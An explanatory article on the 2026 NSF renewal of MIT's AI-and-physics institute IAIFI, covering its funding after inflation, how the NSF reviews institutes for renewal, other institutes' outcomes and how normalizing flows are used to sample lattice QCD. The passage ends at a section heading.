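# The 2026 renewal of IAIFI, the MIT-led institute for AI and physics

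## What the NSF renewed in June 2026

In June 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) renewed its funding for the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI, pronounced "eye-fye"), a collaboration of Boston-area universities led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The renewal lasts five years and raises annual funding from $4 million to $4.98 million, according to MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute*. IAIFI's members use AI to do physics and use physics to understand and improve AI. The institute also trains young researchers to work in both fields.

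According to the University of Oregon (2026), the NSF is the main US federal agency for basic research and education in every field outside medicine. Since 2020 it has led the National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes program (the AI Institutes program), which pays groups of universities to work together on AI for years at a time, usually at about $4 million a year per group. IAIFI belongs to the first round, which had seven institutes, two of them with money from the US Department of Agriculture, according to the Harvard Gazette's *National Science Foundation awards $20M to launch artificial-intelligence institute*. Their subjects included physics, molecular discovery and weather forecasting. The program has grown since then. Project managers from 25 of the institutes contributed to an April 2026 white paper on running such large teams, which IAIFI's managing director, Marisa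 LaFleur, co-wrote.

### The institute and its founding idea

The "fundamental interactions" in the name are the basic forces of nature: gravity, electromagnetism, and the strong and weak nuclear forces. According to MIT News' 2020 article *National Science Foundation announces MIT-led Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions*, physicists describe the world these forces govern with two models, the Standard Model of particle physics at short distances and the Lambda Cold Dark Matter model of cosmology at the largest distances. Extensive experimental evidence supports both models, but they are incomplete. The best-known gap is dark matter, which is essential to the cosmological model but which the Standard Model does not explain.

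Computation is a major obstacle for physicists, who often know the governing equations but cannot solve them in a reasonable time. This is true of the equations for quarks and gluons, the particles inside protons and neutrons. Another problem is the volume of experimental data. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, produces collisions far faster than anyone can store the data from them. IAIFI's founders proposed to address both problems with AI, mostly neural networks.

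A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the energies of particles in a detector, multiplies them by some of the parameters, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a simple curved function. It repeats this over several layers to produce an output. Training sets the parameters. The researcher collects N examples, each an input x with a known right answer y, and defines a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. A common choice is the average squared error, L(θ) = (1/N) Σ (f(x; θ) − y)², where θ stands for all the parameters. A computer then works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. This update replaces θ with θ − η∇L, where η is the size of the step, and the computer repeats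 it thousands or millions of times. Researchers often picture the loss as the height of a landscape, the parameters as map coordinates, and training as a walk downhill. Northeastern Global News' *AI and physics have more in common than you might think* (2026) compares the shape to a mountainside and describes the work of Robin Walters, a computer scientist at Northeastern University and its newest IAIFI member, on why these landscapes have the geometry they do.

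Physics can also help in designing such networks. In 2020 Mike Williams, an MIT physicist and then IAIFI's deputy director, gave translational symmetry as the example. The laws of physics are the same here as a meter to the left, and physicists can derive the conservation of momentum from that fact alone. Images have a similar property, since a cat is a cat wherever it appears in the picture. Convolutional networks have this property built in because they slide one small filter over the whole image. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a layer that connects every pixel to every one of 10,000 outputs has 100 million parameters, while a 3-by-3 filter has nine. With so few parameters, the network can learn from much less data.

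Williams's example is good evidence that symmetry helps AI but weaker evidence that AI needed physicists to find it, because the early designers of convolutional networks drew more on studies of animal vision than on momentum conservation. In the same 2020 announcement, Pulkit Agrawal, an MIT computer scientist and IAIFI researcher, gave examples that came more directly from physics. One is the Boltzmann machine, an early neural network that assigns each of its states an energy E and a probability proportional to e^(−E), the formula physicists use for a gas or a magnet in thermal equilibrium. IAIFI is working on the premise that more elaborate principles from physics will prove useful to AI in the same way.

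The institute sorts its work into four areas: foundational AI, theoretical physics, experimental physics and astrophysics. Foundational AI covers methods meant to be useful outside physics too. The theorists want faster calculations, particularly in nuclear and particle physics, string theory and the quantum mechanics of many particles. The experimenters work on the LHC, on neutrino detectors and on LIGO, the US observatory that detects gravitational waves, the ripples in space from merging black holes. The astrophysicists look for unusual objects and signs of dark matter in survey data that will grow greatly over the next decade.

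IAIFI is based at MIT's Laboratory for Nuclear Science, which was founded in 1946 and now studies cosmology, gravity and quantum information as well as nuclear physics. When IAIFI opened, it had 27 senior investigators, 20 of them physicists and seven AI specialists. Sixteen were at MIT, eight at Harvard and the other three at Northeastern and Tufts. The AI Institutes Virtual Organization's *IAIFI* lists MIT as the primary awardee and the other universities as subawardees, so the NSF's money went to MIT, which passed shares of it to the others.

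### The award and its dates

The NSF announced the first award, roughly $20 million over five years, on August 26, 2020, after a national competition. According to the Harvard Gazette, the proposal won partly because of the Boston area's concentration of experts in both AI and fundamental physics. Papers from this first phase usually acknowledge NSF "Cooperative Agreement PHY-2019786", and that number is the easiest way to identify work the institute says it helped support.

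The renewal is a separate award, number 2525568. The grant-listing site OpenGrants has a copy of the NSF's record, *NSF AI Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI)*. It lists Jesse Thaler, the MIT physicist who founded and directed the institute, as principal investigator and May 31, 2031, as the end date. The copy shows no start date, but the abstract describes a five-year period, so the award presumably began around June 1, 2026.

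The original five-year award began in the late summer of 2020, so it would have ended in the late summer of 2025, some nine months before the new award could have started. The institute was active in between, but its source of funding for those months isn't given in any of the announcements. The most likely explanation is a no-cost extension, in which the NSF gives a grantee more time to spend its existing grant without adding money. FedScoop reported that another institute from the 2020 round had a one-year extension of this kind. If IAIFI did too, its $20 million had to last about five and three-quarter years, or some $3.5 million a year, and the increase to $4.98 million a year is larger in practice than in the official figures.

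The new abstract and the 2020 announcement list the same hard problems (calculating the structure of matter precisely, detecting merging black holes, and extracting new physical laws from noisy data), and both rest on the idea that AI "can directly incorporate physics intelligence". The new abstract is more specific about AI. In it, the institute promises advances in representation learning (how networks encode their inputs), robust AI (systems that keep working when the data shift), and reinforcement learning (systems that learn by trial and reward). The institute also commits to sharing its methods with AI researchers outside physics, on the grounds that society needs trustworthy AI as much as physicists do.

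The amount listed for the award, $4,980,000, covers one year. Five years at that rate comes to $24.9 million, which fits the "nearly $25 million" that Northeastern Global News reported. The smaller figure is what the NSF has so far obligated, or legally committed, and the larger is what it expects to pay in total. The agency often pays for long projects in installments. In a continuing grant, it commits a set sum for a first period, usually a year, and states that it intends to pay for later periods if funds are available and the results justify it. IAIFI's first award was a cooperative agreement, which differs from an ordinary grant in that NSF staff stay substantially involved in the work.

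The record of a sister institute at the University of Colorado Boulder shows the same pattern more clearly. AI Analytics' *AI Institute for Student AI Teaming* lists an estimated total of $20 million for September 2025 to August 2030, with $8 million obligated. IAIFI's record also names five NSF research accounts, with codes that run in steps from 2627 to 3031. These appear to be the budgets of five successive years, though the record does not confirm this. About $19.9 million of the renewal, four-fifths of it, was still only planned when the award began, and it depends on what Congress gives the NSF each year and on how the institute performs.

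The planned funding for IAIFI's second phase is almost a quarter more than the maximum NSF set for an institute award in its 2023 call for proposals, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*. In that call, NSF set awards at $16 million to $20 million over four to five years and warned that it might return proposals outside that range without review.

### The raise after inflation

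The increase from $4.00 million to $4.98 million is 24.5%, about the same as the rise in prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index, which measures what US households pay, rose 25.0%, from 259.9 in August 2020, when the NSF announced the first award, to 324.8 in September 2025. So $4.98 million in September 2025 bought what about $3.98 million had bought in August 2020.

IAIFI's renewed funding is no higher in real terms than what it started with in 2020. At autumn 2025 prices, it was worth about $20,000 a year less than the original $4 million, and each further 1% of inflation before June 2026 takes off about another $40,000. The renewal is still a real increase over the end of the first phase. By September 2025, inflation had reduced the value of a flat $4 million a year to about $3.2 million in 2020 dollars, and the NSF has restored nearly all of that loss.

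The restored sum will lose purchasing power again if it stays at $4.98 million a year for five years. Assuming inflation of 2.5% a year, the fifth-year payment would be worth about $4.5 million in first-year dollars. The consumer price index is only a rough guide, since a research institute spends its money on salaries, stipends and computing rather than groceries and rent. A gap of half a percent is therefore too small to mean much, but the figures do show that the NSF has not paid for an institute a quarter larger than the one it founded.

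The funding rose from $4 million to $4.98 million, but it is also now split among five universities instead of four, so the average per university fell slightly, from $1 million to $996,000. The actual shares were surely unequal, because MIT had well over half of the original investigators.

### What the first phase produced

IAIFI credits its researchers with over 300 peer-reviewed papers and over 200 software packages since 2020. Northeastern Global News reports that the papers had more than 27,000 citations by June 2026, according to Google Scholar. That is about 90 citations per paper, which is high for a set that includes many recent papers. A few very popular papers usually raise such averages considerably. One candidate is the paper on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, an alternative neural network design, which is among the institute's most cited.

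These are the institute's own counts, and they measure activity more than the effect of the grant. IAIFI's senior investigators are professors and staff scientists with laboratories, students and, in most cases, other grants. Split evenly among the original 27, $4 million a year is about $148,000 each, before any spending on fellowships, events or administration. That might support a postdoctoral researcher in an expensive city. Three hundred papers is about two per investigator per year, and many of the 27 would have published at least that much without an institute.

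IAIFI could plausibly have added work that needed physicists and AI researchers to collaborate. Some members described its value in those terms. Edo Berger, a Harvard astronomer, said at the start that the attraction was learning about problems "that I don't think about on a daily basis". Tufts University's *Renewed NSF Funding for Tufts-Linked AI and Physics Institute* reported that Taritree Wongjirad, a Tufts physicist who sits on the institute's board, said after the renewal that students meet a wider range of physics and AI than any one university or experiment could show them. Evidence of a result has to come from particular projects, not from these remarks or the total number of papers.

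### What changes in the second phase

The most concrete change is the addition of a fifth member, Boston University, under Siddharth Mishra-Sharma, a former IAIFI postdoctoral fellow who is now an assistant professor there. MIT and Tufts both list Boston University among the institute's universities, but the abstract of the new award names only MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and Tufts, as did the front page of IAIFI's website in November 2026. The abstract and website may have been slow to reflect the change, or the arrangement may be looser than the announcements imply. It is not public whether Boston University receives a subaward as the other partners do.

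The leadership has also changed. At the time of the renewal, Thaler was on sabbatical, with Williams as interim director and Phiala Shanahan, an MIT nuclear theorist, as interim deputy. A month later, MIT named Thaler head of the Laboratory for Nuclear Science from August 1, 2026, with Williams to succeed him as IAIFI's director (Keller, 2026, *Jesse Thaler named director of the Laboratory for Nuclear Science*). There is some continuity, since Williams helped run the institute from its first day and Thaler now directs the laboratory that houses it. Thaler hopes to bring IAIFI's way of connecting young scientists across fields to the whole laboratory.

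The change in scientific emphasis is less clear. According to MIT News, the new money will let the institute do more of what it calls the "physics of AI", which uses the methods and problems of physics to explain how AI systems work and to improve them. Other projects apply AI to physics questions. In the physics of AI, a researcher might, for example, treat a network in training as a system with a very large number of interacting parts and ask whether it goes through something like a phase transition, an abrupt change like water freezing.

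The phrase has become more prominent, but the aim is old. In 2020 Demba Ba, a Harvard engineer and the project's AI research coordinator, already wanted to look inside the "black box" of neural networks, and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark described the strategy as "using physics to improve AI and AI to improve physics". The world around the institute has changed more. In 2020 few people outside the field had used a large neural network, and by late 2026 more than a billion people use AI. A theory of why these systems behave as they do is now more valuable, and physicists face much more competition to develop one.

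Nobody has announced whether the institute will spend a larger share of its budget on the physics of AI. The universities' statements do not show how the budget is split among the five universities, among the four research areas, or between research and training. They also do not list targets for judging the second phase in 2031. IAIFI wrote in June that it had "ambitious plans" to expand its reach and would share them soon. Its next news item came on October 19, when three of its researchers, Phil Harris, Eric Moreno and Nicole Hartman, won an MIT prize for open data. They had released COLLIDE-2V, a set of one billion simulated LHC collisions that anyone can use to train a neural network.

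## How the NSF decides which AI institutes continue

IAIFI began as a response to NSF 20-503, a call for proposals that the NSF posted on October 8, 2019. The NSF (2019) offered each winning team $16 million to $20 million over four or five years and expected to choose between one and six teams. It also offered planning grants of up to $500,000 to groups not yet ready to run an institute. Applicants had 16 weeks to write a research plan of up to 25 pages and a budget for each of five years.

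The NSF required each institute to bring several organizations together under one lead, hire a managing director or project manager, and set up an outside advisory board. An institute also had to train students and young researchers, recruit from groups underrepresented in science, and pass its results on to companies and other users. Its research had to advance AI itself while drawing problems from another field, an approach the NSF calls "use-inspired". The agency said it would fund work that went "beyond merely applying known techniques".

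Each proposal also had to address at least one of six themes: trustworthy AI, the foundations of machine learning, agriculture, education, chemistry and physics. Under the physics theme, "AI for Discovery in Physics", the NSF suggested using AI to choose in real time which experimental data to keep, speed up simulations of quarks and gluons, and explore the enormous number of possible string theories. All of these fall within IAIFI's program. Other suggestions, such as studying how the genome folds inside a cell, have little to do with fundamental interactions.

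Physics proposals had to show how they would advance both AI and physics, so a team that only wanted faster data analysis would have had a weak case. IAIFI's founders believed in the two-way exchange they described in 2020, but it was also a condition of funding.

Under the call, the NSF made each year's payment depend on a satisfactory annual review and the availability of funds. An institute could reasonably expect the NSF to consider it for a second term, but had no assurance of getting one. In its *AI Institutes Hill Day Booklet* (2023), the NSF described the funding as lasting "an initial five years", and by 2025 at least one institute had an agreement that required a renewal review. Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software, probably overstates the uncertainty a little in *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026), where it says the NSF did not promise renewal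 in this call or the later ones and only offered the opportunity afterward.

### From the fourth year to a decision

According to Granted's summary of the NSF's guidance, the renewal process starts in an institute's fourth year, when its leaders talk to their program officer, the NSF staff member who oversees the award. The institute submits a renewal proposal with its fourth annual review, no later than the end of October in its fifth year. Outside experts review the proposal, and the NSF takes about six months to decide.

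The NSF may also give those experts the institute's annual evaluation reports, so a routine report that a team wrote in its second year can later help or hurt its chances of receiving $20 million.

Starting a new institute takes longer than renewing one. In the most recent open competition, NSF 23-610, the NSF planned to make about five awards from a pool of $100 million. For two of the three themes, teams submitted a six-page preliminary proposal in January 2024 and a full proposal in May. The NSF scheduled interviews with the finalists for November and December. It calls these "reverse site visits" because the team presents to the reviewers instead of hosting them. The NSF expected to announce its decisions around April 2025, eleven months after teams submitted full proposals.

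Reviewers advise the NSF, but its staff make the choice. Nextgov's *NSF Adds 11 New AI Research Institutes to Its Collaborative, Nationwide Network* (2021) described the program's second round, in which a panel of experts assessed the proposals, a small number of teams went through a virtual site visit, and NSF program directors then chose the winners. Some companies and other agencies help pay for institutes. Under the 2023 rules, the NSF could show company partners the finalists' proposals and unsigned reviews before deciding, but the final decision remained the NSF's.

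Granted calls renewal a competition. It is unclear whether institutes compete directly with one another or each must meet a standard, although with a limited budget the result may be much the same.

The NSF must announce its advisory panel meetings in advance, so the public can see when a renewal review takes place but not what it contains. For example, according to NSF's *Proposal Review Panel for Computing & Communication Foundations; Notice of Meeting* (2025), a panel met online from June 2 to June 4, 2025, with TILOS, an optimization institute at the University of California San Diego, because the institute's cooperative agreement called for a renewal review in year four.

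On the main day, TILOS presented its research for an hour and a half. Shorter sessions covered education, work with industry, and what the institute had gained from combining several fields and universities. The panel met students and postdoctoral researchers in private. An hour-long session in the afternoon covered the renewal. At 3:15 p.m. the panel delivered written questions, which TILOS had to answer at 7 a.m. the next day. The panel spent the rest of the last day writing its report and then presented a summary.

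An ordinary progress visit is much the same. NSF's *Proposal Review Panel for Computing & Communication Foundations; Notice of Meeting* (2023) lists nearly the same sessions, and the same overnight questions, for a visit to TILOS in 2023. The main addition in 2025 was the hour on renewal, so an institute in its fourth year has probably already practiced most of what the visit involves.

The NSF closes the sessions in which a panel deliberates because, it says, they involve confidential technical information and personnel matters. Under its *Proposal Review; Notice of Meetings*, the NSF gives the same reasons for closed proposal reviews across the agency and does not announce those meetings individually in the Federal Register.

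IAIFI's reviews are not public. Nobody outside the process can tell what the reviewers thought of its proposal or how close the decision was.

The timing of IAIFI's renewal is also hard to explain. On the schedule Granted describes, an institute whose award began in late summer 2020 would have submitted its proposal by October 2024 and had an answer by about spring 2025. IAIFI's new award came more than a year later. The NSF may have reviewed the proposal late, or approved it and then waited for money.

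### Who received a second award

The table compares IAIFI with five other institutes whose results are known. The NSF founded five of the six in 2020 and AI4OPT in 2021.

| Institute | Subject and lead university | First award | Outcome | New funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFML | Foundations of machine learning, University of Texas at Austin | 2020 | New grant, July 2025 | Part of a $100 million package |
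| iSAT | AI in classrooms, University of Colorado Boulder | 2020 | New grant, July 2025 | $20 million expected by August 2030 |
| MMLI | Discovery of molecules, University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | 2020 | New grant, July 2025 | Part of the same package |
| AI2ES | Weather, climate and coastal oceans, University of Oklahoma | 2020 | No renewal, 2025 | None |
| IAIFI | Fundamental physics, MIT | 2020 | New award, June 2026 | $24.9 million expected by May 2031 |
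| AI4OPT | Optimization, Georgia Tech | 2021 | New award, September 2026 | $20 million, through 2031 |

Granted's article treats AI4OPT as one of the seven institutes of 2020 and counts two renewals among three institutes that had reached the end of their awards. But AI4OPT's theme, "AI Institute for Advances in Optimization", first appeared in the program's second call, issued in August 2020, whose winners started in 2021. The article also leaves out IFML, iSAT and MMLI, which all received new grants on July 29, 2025, according to NSF AIVO's *AIVO News* (2025), the newsletter of the body that links the institutes. On the same day, the NSF announced two new institutes, at Brown and Cornell.

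Five of the original institutes had no Department of Agriculture money, one for each theme apart from agriculture. Four of them now have second awards, and AI2ES does not. Five cases are too few to estimate the odds for the next institute, but a first-round institute that asked for more money had a fair chance of getting it.

IAIFI's award of $4.98 million a year is unusually large. The July 2025 package of $100 million covered five institutes and NSF AIVO, so those institutes received at most $20 million each on average, or $4 million a year. AI4OPT's award also comes to $4 million a year. The NSF made that award three months after IAIFI's, so IAIFI's higher rate does not look like a new standard adjusted for inflation. The public record contains no explanation for the difference.

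Granted's theory is that institutes are renewed rather than shut down when they have a record reviewers can count and a new problem to work on. AI4OPT went into its review with more than 250 publications and 12 technology transfers, and it reorganized its second-phase research around new subjects such as real-time optimization. IAIFI had achievements of its own and a new emphasis on the physics of AI. Both institutes also broadened their partnerships or gave partners a larger role. The University of Southern California's share of AI4OPT, for example, more than doubled to $5.6 million.

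The article offers sensible advice for applicants but poor evidence of how the NSF decides. It relies on the winners' announcements, which institutes write to sound impressive, and doesn't compare them with the failed proposal from AI2ES, which also had plenty of achievements to count.

### The institute that lost its funding

AI2ES worked on AI that weather forecasters could trust. It had received roughly $20 million over five years when the NSF declined to renew its funding in 2025. In FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding* (2025), its director, Amy McGovern, said the decision "destroys AI2ES". The institute had brought together people from seven universities who would not normally have worked together, and McGovern expected that work to stop. It had one more year to spend the rest of its original grant.

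Philippe Tissot, one of the institute's co-leaders, works at Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, a smaller research university than those that usually share in such grants. The grant had supported about 50 students on that campus alone, including ten who came from a community college where the institute had recruited directly. The students gave more than 100 presentations as first authors and won 14 awards.

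Alan Gerard is a meteorologist who retired after about 35 years at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the National Weather Service. He worried about the supply of trained people. He also valued the institute's efforts to make sure forecasters understood and trusted AI forecasts, because NOAA would find those efforts hard to replace by itself.

McGovern and Tissot had just lost their funding, and neither could say what would have happened to the students without it. Some would surely have found other research projects. Still, the numbers from Corpus Christi are good evidence that the institute met the 2019 call's requirements for training and recruitment, at least on that campus.

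The NSF gave no reason. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the institutes were "a key part" of the administration's AI strategy, praised the first group and said that "additional award actions remain possible, subject to appropriations". IAIFI received one such award the following June.

The evidence that politics drove the decision is circumstantial. The administration had cut back NSF grants, barred funding for subjects such as diversity and environmental justice, and proposed eliminating NOAA's research office. An institute that studied climate and recruited underrepresented students was in an awkward position, partly because it had followed the priorities of the original call. But the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had spoken in favor of AI weather forecasting at a Senate hearing that same week, and a weak review or a shortage of money would explain the outcome equally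 well.

### The budget behind the decisions

The program's money comes from the NSF's budget, which the White House asked Congress to cut by more than half for fiscal year 2026, from $9.06 billion to about $3.9 billion. Congress instead provided $8.75 billion, about 3% less than the year before, in a law signed in January 2026. The White House again asked for a cut of more than half for 2027. The budget Congress passed for 2026 allowed for IAIFI's renewal, but most of the renewal's money depends on later budgets.

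IAIFI's $4.98 million a year is about 0.06% of the NSF's 2026 budget. The AI Institutes program had 29 institutes in July 2025. At $4 million each, they cost about $116 million a year, some of which comes from other agencies, companies and foundations. That is at most 1.3% of the NSF's budget, and IAIFI accounts for about 4% of the program. Cancelling every institute would save very little, but halving the agency's budget would affect most programs of this size.

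Larger sums for AI in science are going to the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and many of the government's largest supercomputers. In November 2025, a presidential order started the department's Genesis Mission, a plan to connect those computers, the laboratories' data and AI models in one research platform. In December, the department announced more than $320 million for the mission's first projects, about 64 times IAIFI's annual funding and almost three times that of the entire AI Institutes program.

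The Genesis money goes largely into shared computing, data and models, while the NSF pays mostly for university researchers and their students. A physicist at IAIFI could benefit from both, but the comparison shows that Genesis is now the government's main investment in AI for science.

Researchers currently cannot apply to start a new NSF AI institute. In November 2026 the agency's program page, *National Artificial Intelligence Research*, still listed the themes of the 2023 call, whose last deadline passed in May 2024. Granted also lists the program as possibly closed to applications. Unless the NSF issues a new call, it can keep the program going only by renewing existing institutes, so each refusal would leave the program with one fewer institute.

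### Long awards and small grants

McGovern argues that large awards make people work together in ways that grants to one or two researchers cannot. The NSF made a similar argument in 2019, saying that institutes could take on larger problems over longer periods than its typical grants. IAIFI is a plausible example. A physicist and a computer scientist who want to try an odd idea together may struggle to get a small grant, because reviewers in each field may see the project as belonging to the other. An institute can pay for a student to try it.

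The length of a grant also affects hiring. IAIFI appoints postdoctoral fellows for three years, which would be difficult on a grant with eighteen months left. Even five-year awards don't remove the problem. In July 2025, eleven months before its renewal, the institute was advertising fellowships that would run until about 2029.

The opposing case is that the same money could fund many small grants instead. If a small grant costs $200,000 a year, IAIFI's budget would pay for about 25 of them. The NSF could choose each on its merits, from anywhere in the country, and one bad choice would waste about 4% of the money. It could also stop funding the weakest projects without harming the rest, whereas one decision ended AI2ES's funding for all seven universities. Small grants also need no managing director, advisory board or three-day site visit.

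In *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013), Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie compared the grants of Canadian university researchers with their later publications and citations. Researchers with more money had somewhat more impact, but less per dollar, and Fortin and Currie concluded that agencies would do better to fund more people than to give larger sums to a few.

Their result applies only loosely to an institute like IAIFI, because they studied funding concentrated in individual researchers. IAIFI's first award came to about $148,000 a year for each original investigator, so financially the institute resembles a bundle of small grants with a shared staff and training program. The case for it depends on whether the shared staff and training produce enough joint work to justify their cost and the risk of tying so many people to one funding decision.

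The end of AI2ES will partly test McGovern's claim that smaller awards can't keep such a group working together. If its members stop publishing together once the money runs out, McGovern was right. If they continue, the result will be harder to interpret, because they may never have needed an institute, or five years of one may have been enough to make the collaboration last.

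## Simulating quarks and gluons with generative models

Phiala Shanahan's group at MIT and several outside collaborators are trying to speed up simulations of quarks and gluons with generative models, which produce new samples from a given probability distribution, as image generators do. The project is one of IAIFI's longest-running and began before the institute was founded. A generated image can still be useful if it is slightly off, but physicists use these simulations to test the Standard Model, and an error of unknown size would make the test worthless.

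The theory of quarks and gluons is quantum chromodynamics (QCD). Pen-and-paper methods fail at the energies found inside a proton, so physicists use lattice QCD, which replaces continuous space-time with a four-dimensional grid. The quarks sit on the grid points and the gluon field on the links between neighboring points. Each link holds a 3-by-3 matrix from a family called SU(3), and each matrix takes eight real numbers to specify. A complete set of these matrices is called a field configuration, U. A grid with 16 points in each direction of space and 32 in time has 131,072 points and four links per point, so specifying one configuration takes about 4.2 million numbers.

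The theory gives each configuration a number S(U), called the action, and a probability exp(−S(U))/Z. Dividing by Z, the sum of exp(−S) over all configurations, makes the probabilities add up to one. The Boltzmann machine uses the same formula, taken from thermal physics, with energy in place of the action. To predict a measurable quantity, a physicist draws N configurations with these probabilities and averages the quantity over them. The statistical error shrinks as 1/√N if the configurations are independent. Because real space-time has no known grid, the physicist repeats the calculation with smaller and smaller spacings and extrapolates the results to zero spacing. Typical spacings are below 0.1 femtometers (fm), about a tenth of a proton's radius.

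### Why the standard sampler slows down

The usual way to draw configurations is Hybrid Monte Carlo, explained in Cheng and Stratikopoulou's *Lecture Notes on Normalizing Flows for Lattice Quantum Field Theories* (2025). The computer gives the current configuration a random push and follows its motion for a while, treating the action as a hilly landscape. It then accepts the new configuration with probability min(1, exp(−ΔH)), where ΔH is the energy error from following the motion in finite steps. Otherwise, it counts the old one again. In the long run this produces the right probabilities, but each configuration resembles the one before it.

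Physicists measure the resemblance between successive configurations by the autocorrelation time τ, and getting one independent configuration takes about 2τ updates. The sampler behaves roughly like a random walker, which needs about n² steps to get n steps from its starting point. When the grid spacing is halved, a change spreading over a fixed physical distance must cross twice as many grid points, so it takes four times as many updates. Each update also requires more computation, because halving the spacing in four dimensions multiplies the number of points by 16.

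Topology makes the slowdown much worse. A smooth gluon field has a topological charge Q, a whole number that describes how the field winds around itself, a bit like the number of twists in a closed belt. Small local changes to the field can't alter Q. On a coarse grid the field can still move from one value of Q to another, but the barriers between values grow as the grid gets finer, and eventually the simulation stays at one value for its whole run, a problem called topological freezing. Freezing ruins calculations of Q, and Bonanno, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling flow-based approaches for topology sampling in SU(3) gauge theory* that it can also bias calculations of other quantities, such as particle masses.

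The same group quantified the problem in October 2026, for a theory with gluons but no quarks. *Ergodic topology sampling toward the continuum with Stochastic Normalizing Flows* (Bonanno, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2026) reports autocorrelation times for Q² that correspond to about 10 updates at a spacing a of 0.10 fm and about 4,200 (uncertain by half) at 0.039 fm. The growth fits either an exponential or a power law of about a⁻⁷. Under the power law, halving the spacing multiplies the number of updates by about 128.

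### Turning noise into field configurations

A normalizing flow draws each configuration from scratch in one pass instead of through a chain of small updates, so successive samples are independent.

The computer first draws random noise z from a simple distribution with a known density q₀(z), such as completely random link matrices. It then applies an invertible function f, built from neural networks, to get a configuration U = f(z). The density of the results follows from how much f stretches the space. If f doubled every number on a line, the samples would spread over twice the length and their density would halve. In many dimensions the stretching factor is the determinant of the Jacobian J, the matrix that records how each output changes with each input, so that

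q(U) = q₀(z) / |det J(z)|.

For an arbitrary function, the time to compute this determinant grows nearly as the cube of the number of variables. With 4.2 million variables, one sample would take on the order of 10²⁰ operations. Flows therefore use restricted functions. These usually make the time proportional to the number of variables, as Lawrence explains in the 2025 review *Machine-learning approaches to accelerating lattice simulations*.

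A common choice is the coupling layer, which divides the links into an active set and a frozen set. A neural network uses the frozen links to compute how to change the active ones. The layer can be undone because the frozen links stay the same, so the same network can compute the change again from the output. The Jacobian is also triangular, with zeros on one side of the diagonal, so its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. The next layer freezes different links, and after enough layers every link has changed many times.

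Unlike image generators, which need millions of example images, the lattice flow needs no examples because physicists already have a formula for S. During training, the computer draws samples from the flow and minimizes the average of log q(U) + S(U). Up to the constant log Z, this loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and it is smallest when q(U) equals exp(−S(U))/Z everywhere. Training doesn't require knowing Z, since adding a constant to the loss doesn't change its gradient. However, the loss uses only configurations the flow produces, so if the flow almost never produces some important kind of configuration, training does little to correct this.

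### Exact answers from an imperfect network

No trained flow matches the target perfectly, so physicists correct its output. For each sample they compute a weight

w(U) = exp(−S(U)) / q(U),

which is large where the flow produces too few configurations and small where it produces too many. They then estimate a quantity O as the average of O × w divided by the average of w.

The estimate is right for almost any q, whatever the quality of the network. Averaging O × w over the flow's samples means summing q × (exp(−S)/q) × O over all configurations. The q cancels, leaving the sum of exp(−S) × O, which is Z times the true average of O. By the same argument, the average of w is Z, so dividing the first average by the second gives the true average of O.

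The alternative is an accept-or-reject step, in which the flow proposes a new configuration U′ to replace the current U, and the computer accepts it with probability min(1, w(U′)/w(U)). Once the configurations follow the target distribution, moves from U to U′ happen at a rate of q(U) × q(U′) × min(w(U), w(U′)) / Z. Swapping U and U′ leaves this expression unchanged, so moves in both directions are equally frequent and the distribution does not change.

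Both corrections require the flow to have some chance of producing every configuration the theory allows, and both become exact only as the number of samples grows. Within those limits, a poor network wastes computer time but doesn't give a wrong answer. Users therefore don't have to trust the network or test it on examples, as they do in most uses of AI. IAIFI's collider physicists build a different kind of guarantee into some of their networks.

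A poor network lowers the effective sample size (ESS), which is the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight. If all the weights are equal, the ESS is 1. Suppose instead that four samples have weights 1, 1, 1 and 5. The average weight is 2, and its square is 4. The squared weights are 1, 1, 1 and 25, which average 7. The ESS is therefore 4/7, or about 0.57, so the four samples are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones.

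The ESS can be misleadingly high when the samples miss configurations that the flow underproduces. If the computer had stopped after the first three samples, all with weight 1, the ESS would have been a perfect 1, because the underproduced configuration hadn't yet appeared. A flow that misses a whole value of the topological charge can keep a high ESS over many samples, so a high ESS is convincing only with a large number of samples or an independent check.

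### Building in gauge symmetry

Quarks and gluons carry a kind of charge called color, and physicists can choose the axes for measuring color separately at every grid point. A change of axes, g, alters every link matrix but nothing measurable. The action also stays the same, because it depends only on products of links around closed loops. This invariance is called gauge symmetry. Specifying the axes takes eight numbers at each of the grid's 131,072 points, so about one million of the 4.2 million numbers in a configuration describe only the choice of axes.

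An ordinary network would have to learn from experience that all these versions of a configuration are equally likely. A gauge-equivariant flow satisfies

f(g·U) = g·f(U),

so changing the axes and then applying the flow gives the same result as applying the flow and then changing the axes. If the initial noise has the symmetry too, the flow gives equivalent configurations exactly the same density, before any training.

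The designers get this property by working with loops. A layer multiplies an active link by neighboring frozen links to form a closed loop and changes only features of the loop that don't depend on the axes, such as its eigenvalues. It then calculates the active link needed to produce the new loop.

Lawrence points out that the results would be correct even without the built-in symmetry, because the weights or the accept-or-reject step would fix the errors. Building in the symmetry makes the flow easier to train. Elsewhere in AI, larger networks and more computing have tended to beat built-in knowledge, but in their review *Machine learning for lattice QCD*, Kanwar, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), including Shanahan, think gauge symmetry is an exception because it has so many dimensions. They describe the evidence as anecdotal but strong.

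One comparison in Lawrence's review favors physics even more. In a two-dimensional gauge theory, an early gauge-equivariant flow with about a million parameters reached an ESS of 48%. A flow with only 420 parameters, modeled on a formula that physicist Martin Lüscher derived before deep learning, reached 70%. Physicists can solve that theory exactly, so the result may not carry over to QCD, but it suggests that some of the early networks were much larger than necessary.

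### From scalar fields to four dimensions

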